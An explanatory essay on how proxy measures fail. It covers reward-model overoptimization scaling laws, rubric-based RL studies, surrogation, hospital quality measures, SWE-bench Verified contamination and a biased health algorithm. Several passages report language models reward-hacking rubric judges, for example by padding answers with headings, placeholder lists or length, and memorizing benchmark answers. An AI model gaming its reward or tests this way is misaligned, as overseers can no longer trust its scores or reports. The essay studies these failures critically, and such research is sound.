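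For best-of-*n*, the standard formula for the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *n* = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9, so *d* is about 2.4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and not always exact. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of a thousand changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

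The gold reward first rose with *d* and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured relative to the starting model:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values for both. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to the starting model's level at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Optimizing somewhat past the peak loses part of the gain, and going far past it makes the model worse than the starting model, even though its proxy score keeps rising.

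Independent normal noise would only slow the rise in gold reward, so it cannot explain why gold reward then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. They expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable models.

Within one setup, the failure was predictable. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to *n* = 60,000. This partly contradicts the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can predict where optimization will make a proxy fail. But the prediction required gold scores at lower optimization pressure, and an institution that adopts an untested proxy lacks that kind of evidence.

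Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward declined less as optimization continued. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

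They also calculated what might happen if developers refitted the reward model during training. If each of *k* rounds covers a distance *d*/*k* and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold reward rises by β*d* log *k*. Fresh data would therefore reduce some of the loss that β describes, but none of the shortfall already present in α.

The same rise and fall occurs in training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when the gold reward is replaced with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4.

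### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but Gao's team found no clean formula for how much better. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026.

Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows. Let σ be the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed, no way of using the data can raise the average true reward by more than

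σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The term with *M* comes from the number of answers compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the most anyone can do with them is find the best of those 2*pM*. The expected maximum of *m* normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log *m*).

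Suppose *p* = 1 and *K* is not the constraint. The limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37 percent. The formula also implies that a developer should let *K* grow with the logarithm of *pM*. A smaller *K* leaves available gains unused, and a larger one adds pressure that cannot yield more true reward from the same data. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so experiments are needed to find out whether true reward falls once *K* goes past that point.

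Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* selection reached, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1 percent. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0 percent, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root curve, though tests on the larger proxies favored the square root. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula. The researchers also selected among answers from a fixed model and used no human labels, so it remains unknown whether the same law holds when developers train a model on people's choices.

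### A rubric as the proxy

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. For a question about a childhood elbow injury, one criterion is that the answer gives the age range in which the injury is most common. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but it can be incomplete, and the judge can still misapply it.

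In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical prompts, each with about 30 grading criteria. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to 1,000 other medical questions, using rubrics written by physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost twenty times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks and treated its score as the gold score.

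The proxy and gold scores both rose at first. Near step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length. The average reward on the training prompts was 98 percent in medicine and 95 percent in science, so anyone watching only that number would have thought the training had succeeded.

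As a remedy, Yang and colleagues proposed ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion would earn a reward only some of the time. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable. The table gives gold scores, in percent, for training with all the criteria and with about half of them dropped. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

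| Model size and subject | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late, full rubric | Late, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

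The remedy slowed the decline without stopping it. For the largest model on science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. The peaks hardly moved, so the main benefit was that training too long did less damage. On the medical questions, stopping the ordinary run near step 240 would have given a score of 31.2, slightly better than the late average with the remedy, but a developer would need the expensive judge to know when to stop.

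The medical gains are also less certain than they appear in the table, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the medium-sized model on medical questions, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run gave the 26.2 in the table, while the other gave 23.1, no better than the 23.2 under the full rubric. The difference between these two runs is larger than the medical gain for the largest model. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from one run.

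The largest model did slightly worse on medical questions when about 60 percent of the criteria were dropped than when it was trained on the full rubric. It also did slightly worse with a different method, which gave extra weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method concentrated pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

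### Rewarding the look of legal writing

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested a much cruder proxy. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question and rewarded its answers for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon, and length, but not for correctness. They recorded correctness separately as a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

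Over about four hours of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero even as the model's performance collapsed. On 320 test questions, the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 percent before training to 10.9 percent afterwards, and the share answered correctly fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent. Because a missing answer scores 0, the true reward on these questions works out to about +0.10 before training and +0.03 after it. The way an outcome check scores one kind of failure can therefore cause it to miss a severe drop in performance.

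Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as learned evasiveness, but the model's answers may instead have been cut off before they reached the "yes" or "no". The prompt asked for that verdict at the end, answers were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and propose testing the trained model with a higher limit. Either way, optimizing the proxy made the model nearly useless for its task. The study used one training run, and few developers would adopt a reward that ignores correctness, so it illustrates how such failures can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

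Their warning signal also failed. They had designed a separate score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, the score was near its maximum for almost every answer, so it could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Accuracy in this study began falling within the first tenth of training, without rising first. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that when a proxy is imperfect, true reward may follow the familiar rise and fall, but it may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Developers therefore cannot count on a safe early period in which to notice problems.

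### If the gold score is only another proxy

The gold score in the 2022 study was a reward model's output, and in the rubric study it was one language model's rating of another's answers. A skeptic can therefore object that the curves show only that two measures diverged, not that anything people value was lost. Gao and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people intend, which can arise when labelers choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

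Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias cannot explain their result. A judge that always scores five points too low lowers the whole gold curve by five points, but cannot make it turn downwards while the proxy rises. They admit that a bias that changes with the answers could have this effect. If the stronger judge scored long lists lower than a doctor or patient would, its scores might fall as lists became more common, even if the answers were just as useful.

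The two measures rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions as optimization pressure grew. They could not have diverged if both still rose and fell with quality, so at least one must have stopped tracking it.

Finding out which one failed requires a different kind of evidence. The legal study provides it because its questions have known answers and a missing answer is useless. The 2026 testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead plants biases in the judge that supplies the reward. The researchers therefore know the proxy's flaws and can check whether a model exploits them without relying on a second judge's overall opinion.

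The objection is most damaging to gold scores that look reassuring. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against rubrics and graded them with a panel of three leading language models from different companies. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts usually agree with one another. When a weak judge supplied the training reward, the familiar pattern of over-optimization appeared. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent.

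With a strong judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and the training score and the panel's score rose together, which would have counted as success by the standard of the earlier experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the trained medical model's answers with the original model's. The panel favored the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel favored the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

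The rubrics are a likely reason. In a sample of them, 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 percent depended on being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers met more criteria and also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, not a proven cause, and their rubric-free verdict still comes from language models, which may share blind spots. But a gold score that uses the same rubric as the proxy can only show whether a judge misapplied the rubric, not whether the rubric left something out. The quality people care about may therefore have started to fall well before such a score peaks.

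## How a proxy becomes hard to replace

Researchers who see a gold score fall during training can stop the run and go back to an earlier copy of the model. A university department can't reverse course this way when it learns, after twelve years, that its publication count is a poor guide. Its members have come to think of good research as published research, and if it is the only department to drop the count, it will look worse to everyone who still uses it. Some of these obstacles start to form as soon as people see the number.

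### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Suppose a company wants loyal customers and surveys them every month. Its managers may come to treat the survey score as loyalty itself, and celebrate a rise that came from rewording a question. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) called this tendency *surrogation*. It drew on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, which holds that people often deal with a hard question by answering an easier one, usually without noticing. Whether customers are loyal is hard to judge, so managers may look up the latest score instead.

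In two experiments, the researchers compared managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers whose pay depended on several. Those paid on a single measure showed stronger surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal itself. One plausible reason is that several measures seldom move together, and when they diverge, people remember that none of them is the goal.

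Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) then found, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves were less prone to surrogation. Deliberating about a strategy without choosing it did not have this effect, which surprised the researchers. If the same holds in real organizations, surrogation should increase with staff turnover, because newcomers inherit both the measure and a strategy someone else chose.

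Pay makes surrogation worse, but *Surrogation* (2018), a later experimental paper, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause it even when nobody's pay depended on the number. Its experiments also supported the idea that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded people's brain activity as they read phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. People who showed more activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. This correlation does not prove that making managers think for longer would reduce surrogation.

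A department can therefore end up guided by a publication count it never meant to adopt. If it lists publications on its website, members may start to judge one another by the number, even though no job depends on it. Taking the list down later might not stop them. People who no longer distinguish papers from research also have little reason to ask for an outcome check, since the count already seems sufficient to them. However, the experiments show only how easily surrogation starts, not how long it lasts after a measure is removed.

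### When a score replaces a person's values

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar process in people's personal values. A relative of his took a long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily totals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. *Value capture*, as he defines it, happens when people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounter a simplified and usually quantified version of those values, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances.

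This definition excludes the controlled use of a proxy. For example, someone can aim for more steps for a few months, ask whether their body feels any better, and drop the target if it does not. Value capture begins when people stop making such small outcome checks, and they may not notice that they have stopped. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still sincerely says they aim for truth and understanding, but judges each finished article by its citations and the journal's rank, then writes more articles like the ones that scored well.

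Nguyen offers several reasons why people favor simple public scores. People tend to believe what they can easily understand, and everyone is familiar with numbers. Scores are also easy to defend to strangers. An applicant can explain in one sentence why she chose the law school ranked ninth over the one ranked thirtieth, but would need much longer to explain why the culture of the lower-ranked school suited her. Clear goals are also pleasant. Games appeal to people partly because players know exactly what they should do and how well they have done it, and a metric brings some of that relief into working life. Once a profession accepts the same metric, its members can also understand one another's ambitions without much explanation.

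People can put a score ahead of what it measures even when they get no material reward for doing so. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplifies. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, writes that readers largely ignored the report, while governments became intent on raising their rank even though nothing concrete depended on it. The surrogation experiments found the same thing on a much smaller scale.

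Value capture is hard to undo partly because it weakens the signals that would prompt someone to undo it. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their lives go. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and climbing trips began to leave him happy and restored. Someone whose values the scale had captured might have taken the misery as a reason to train harder.

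People can still notice such signals, but it may take them a long time. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, the page for a podcast episode about Nguyen's 2026 book of the same name, recounts how he was captured by the journal rankings of academic philosophy. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession after ten years, and only then stopped chasing the rankings. He observes that a player can quit a game without consequence, while an employee who ignores performance targets can lose the job.

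Helping to choose a metric protects people only partly. In a slightly fictionalized example, Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The group set its own targets of 5 percent more faculty positions and, over a longer period, a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. He would have liked to push for creative work too, but the group's representatives kept changing and could not have tracked creativity from year to year. He calls this *value swamping*. The members chose their own goals, but only from those that a large group can follow. Choi and his colleagues found that choosing a strategy may help people remember that a measure is not the goal, but it would not have added creativity to the group's targets.

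### The case for shared scores

Nguyen would keep standardized goals for efforts such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. These require cooperation among huge numbers of people who know little about one another's lives, so they need a target they all understand in the same way. He would leave matters such as fitness and family life to individuals and small groups. The historian Jerry Muller, a well-known critic of metrics quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, likewise blames "metric fixation", not measurement itself.

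Shared scores also make it harder for an institution to hide poor work. According to 99% Invisible, when New York began to judge police precincts by arrests and closed cases, the numbers at first exposed corruption and bias. Officers later gamed them, for example by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Nguyen admits that he learned this story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it is weak evidence.

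Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010) recall in *Accountability Measures* that US hospitals once strongly resisted collecting and publishing data on the quality of their care. Between 2002, when standardized national reporting began, and 2009, the share of eligible heart attack patients who received a beta-blocker on leaving hospital rose from 87.3 to 98.3 percent. Across all the measures that Chassin and colleagues consider sound, performance rose from 81.8 to 95.4 percent, but the number of such measures also grew from 8 to 22, so the two figures cover different sets of measures. Virtually every hospital took part, so there is no comparison group to show how much performance would have improved without the reporting.

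But accountability also makes a measure hard to replace. Hospitals can compare themselves with one another, and with their own past, only if they all count the same thing in the same way for years. Anyone who replaces a measure loses that continuous record, even if the new measure is better.

### Antibiotics within four hours

One measure in the national hospital program went wrong. Some studies had suggested that patients with pneumonia did better if they received antibiotics within the first several hours. The program therefore scored each hospital on the percentage of its adult pneumonia patients who received a first dose within four hours of arriving.

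The measure gained authority quickly. From 2002, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, required them to report on at least two of four sets of measures, one of which covered pneumonia. The timing measure appeared in October 2003, and care from January 2004 onward counted toward hospitals' public scores. In the same year, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, began to financially penalize hospitals that did not report their data. Low scores carried no penalty, but more than 98 percent of acute care hospitals took part.

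The physician Robert Wachter, in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), described how the door-to-antibiotics measure affected emergency departments. The original studies concerned patients with a known diagnosis, but three hours into a visit, an emergency physician may not yet know whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. Doctors used to keep investigating until they knew, but the measure gave them a strong reason to start antibiotics first. By Wachter's account, the measure rested on weak evidence, nobody had tested it in the field, and emergency physicians had no say in it. Many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had also conducted the studies behind it.

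Within a few years, in 2006, Mark Metersky and other researchers warned in the journal *Chest* that trying to meet such targets might be increasing antibiotic resistance, causing avoidable side effects and masking other illnesses, HCPLive reported. American Medical News (2008) described a February 2007 study that linked excessive antibiotic use under the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous bowel infection, at a small rural hospital. A study published in February 2008 found that physicians had become 39 percent more likely to misdiagnose hospital patients as having pneumonia.

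By July 2008, the Joint Commission and the Medicare agency had relaxed the limit from four hours to six. The revised measure also excluded cases with an uncertain diagnosis. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit from its guideline, recommending only that treatment begin in the emergency department. Wachter noted that the six-hour rule also lacked proper evidence, though he expected it to do less harm.

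In *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, however, Friedberg and colleagues (2009) found no statistically significant change in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after public reporting began. They analyzed national data on 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10 percent of these visits before public reporting and 11 percent afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34 percent before and 35 percent afterwards. The survey could not show whether each diagnosis was correct, but if false diagnoses had increased while the total stayed level, doctors would have had to miss a matching number of real cases. Friedberg and colleagues concluded that their results did not support relaxing the limit.

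Both sets of findings could be right. The national survey covered only the first two years of reporting, and its average included hospitals that may have cared very little about their score. An earlier study looked at hospitals that volunteered for a pilot program with bonuses tied to antibiotic timing. Those with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and other conditions that did not call for them. The harm may therefore have been concentrated in the hospitals under the most pressure, and a national average could easily miss it.

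In August 2010, Chassin and colleagues judged that the measure had "undoubtedly" led doctors to give antibiotics to people who did not have pneumonia. They listed the six-hour version as one of six measures, out of the program's 28, that should no longer count toward accreditation, public reporting or payment. Wachter was one of the four authors, so their judgment does not independently confirm his earlier view. The Joint Commission was already building their criteria into its programs, but a 2012 paper, *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*, still described the six-hour limit as a current standard. A direct check against patient deaths also came late. In *When quality measures go bad*, the medical blogger nst (2011) cites a nationwide analysis from that year in which Quattromani, Powell and others found no association between hospitals' timing scores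 and patient deaths.

By 2010, a small industry of vendors supplied the program with data, much of it from painstaking reviews of paper records. The Joint Commission and the Medicare agency had worked to make their definitions identical so that hospitals could collect most of the data only once. This saved much labor, but it also meant the two national bodies had to make changes together, and a hospital that doubted the measure could not just stop reporting it. Changing the measure from four hours to six left these arrangements in place, which probably made the measure easier to revise than to remove.

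### Why nobody leaves alone

Competition can keep a proxy in use even without a regulator. Suppose ten researchers compete for five jobs, which go to those with the most papers. In the time available, each can write two careful papers or six thin ones. Each has an even chance of a job whether they all write careful papers or all write thin ones, but the field gets worse research if they write thin ones. Once they are all writing thin papers, anyone who goes back to careful work alone is certain not to get a job, even though all ten might prefer to change together.

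Nguyen summarizes a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how American law schools changed after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them. They found that many schools had pursued distinct missions, such as serving poorer local communities, which the ranking formula did not count. Schools that kept to these missions fell in the rankings, and donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Most schools gave up their missions and focused on what the formula rewarded, chiefly the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. Administrators had reason to do this even if they did not believe in the rankings, because applicants and donors did.

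Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses the term *lock-in* for cases where people widely acknowledge that a proxy is distorting their work but feel unable to act on the problem, and the distortion continues. He built a computer simulation of how this could happen. Each simulated competitor's way of working is oriented more toward the real goal or more toward the proxy. In every round, competitors adjust their effort after seeing how their rivals score. Some low scorers then drop out, and newcomers replace them, inheriting the winners' ways of working with small variations. Proxy-oriented work can therefore spread even if no competitor decides to cut corners, because those who work that way are more likely to survive.

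The damage this does depends on the angle between the goal and the proxy. Braganza defines the information in a proxy as the cosine of that angle. At 60 degrees it is 0.5, so effort aimed at the proxy achieves half as much for the goal as the same effort aimed directly at it. At 120 degrees it is −0.5, and effort aimed at the proxy sets the goal back. In the simulation, corruption tends to settle at a level that depends on this information and on how strongly people want to do their job well for its own sake. So competition on a poor proxy need not ruin a field completely, though we can't tell from a simulation where any real field will settle. Braganza adds that the waste stays hidden as long as people judge the system mainly by the proxy.

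### Trained behavior and a common benchmark

A proxy used to train an AI model can keep affecting the model's behavior after the developer stops using it. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. If a reward model has given higher scores to long answers throughout training, deleting the reward model will not make the answers shorter. The developer has to train the model to give shorter answers, or go back to a copy saved before the training and lose whatever useful things the model learned since. The model's answers may also enter the training data of later models, because developers reuse them or because people post them online. A later model can then learn to give long answers even if its own developer never used that reward model.

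Gaps in an institution's records can carry over in a similar way to programs trained on them. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of algorithms that predict student success and optimize for graduation rates. Such data don't include whether students became more curious or reflective, so a program trained on them is likely to leave that out too.

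Developers also depend on shared proxies to compare their models with other companies'. For coding, they came to use SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix solves the problem without breaking anything else.

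Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the description was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to exclude it, which removed 68.3 percent. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on the new version, compared with 16 percent on the original.

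The new benchmark had authority from the start. OpenAI used it as one of several tests in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities, and other developers began to report their scores on it when they released models. At the launch, OpenAI had warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, since the projects were public. The research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed, largely because three people had vetted each one.

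OpenAI withdrew its support on February 23, 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of the full 500, which is already well above Epoch AI's estimate. If those 82 could not be solved without having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84 percent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 percent.

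The warning about training data had also proved correct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

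This was mostly a case of a useful measure getting worse, since OpenAI maintains that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. But eighteen months passed between the warning and the withdrawal. The tasks were public and fixed, so anyone could run the benchmark. This helped make it popular, but it also contributed to its decline because the answers could get into training data. OpenAI also probably gave up little by leaving when it did. The top score had risen by only six points in six months, so a developer had less to gain from reporting a new one.

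Others had reasons to keep using the benchmark. The official SWE-bench site still had a leaderboard for the Verified tasks in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI had overhauled its testing setup and rerun key models on the benchmark eleven days before OpenAI's announcement. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, but has continued to maintain it.

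## Why evidence about a proxy arrives late

Hospitals usually know within weeks whether a patient with pneumonia has died, but the antibiotic timing measure had been in use for about eight years when a nationwide analysis compared hospitals' scores with patient deaths. Waiting for outcomes to happen cannot explain a delay that long. Evidence can also arrive late for reasons that more time does not fix: an institution may see outcomes only for the cases its proxy selected, never compare its outcome records with the proxy, or judge the outcome by the proxy itself or something closely related.

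### Outcomes that take time

Suppose a company adjusts a tutoring program every week to raise pupils' quiz scores, and wants to know whether the pupils still understand the material a year later. By the time it gets its first answer, it has made 52 adjustments. Every later result also describes a version of the program that is 52 adjustments out of date. In general, the number of adjustments made before a result arrives is the delay divided by the time between adjustments.

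If the proxy works at first, the early results will be reassuring. Suppose that after *k* weekly rounds of adjustments, pupils' understanding has changed by *k*(40 − *k*) units. It improves until week 20, then declines, and is back at its starting level by week 40, twelve weeks before the company has any outcome data. In week 53 the company learns that its first round helped. The reported results improve until week 72, and the first sign of decline arrives in week 73. By then, understanding is about 2,400 units below where it started, after a peak gain of 400. A real decline would probably level off sooner, but the company would still learn about it long after it began.

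One long training run against a reward model can change a system more in a day than a year of small edits, so fifty-two rounds of adjustment do not always amount to heavy pressure. Adjusting the program less often therefore helps only if the adjustments do not get larger to compensate.

Even a delay of a few hours in the evidence matters if users give feedback sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for those in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many then came back to say they regretted it, often because the message did not sound like them. Users who give a draft a thumbs-up have not yet seen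 how the other person will react. Conversations with the potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Outcomes for selected cases only

A department that hires by publication count learns how its hires turn out, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose it hires the ten candidates with the longest publication lists out of 100, and eight of them do good research. If 72 of the 90 rejected candidates would also have done good research, choosing at random would have worked about as well. If only nine would have, the count was very useful. The department's records look the same in both cases, and it won't learn which is true by hiring the same way for another ten years.

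The decision to hire someone can also change the outcome. New hires get salaries, students and laboratories, so the department may mistake success that the job made possible for evidence that the count is valid.

An institution sometimes hears only from the people who come back. The Claude study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so it missed anyone who sent a message, lost a friend and never told Claude. The researchers found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had taken distorted actions, and in 0.048 percent that they had adopted distorted beliefs. They consider these figures a likely lower bound. Some users in the second group had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them. Most of the group still held their distorted beliefs and expressed no regret.

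Late evidence is a particular problem for a company that judges its chatbot by how often people return. Users who leave because the chatbot harmed them may never explain why, and users who have become dependent on it look satisfied because they keep returning.

### Records that nobody compares

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing, appointments and help coordinating their care. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

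The program was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs. It used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to estimate how much their care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients in the top 45 percent.

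The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The researchers then linked the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results in electronic health records. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

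The scores predicted cost accurately but understated how sick Black patients were, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

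Developers had some reason to choose cost, since the programs aimed partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. But when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so its evaluation could not reveal that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores.

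The researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted, to see how much that choice mattered. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
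| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only what the algorithm predicted, to a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, though that reduction describes predictions rather than the care patients later received. When the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on improvements for a future version.

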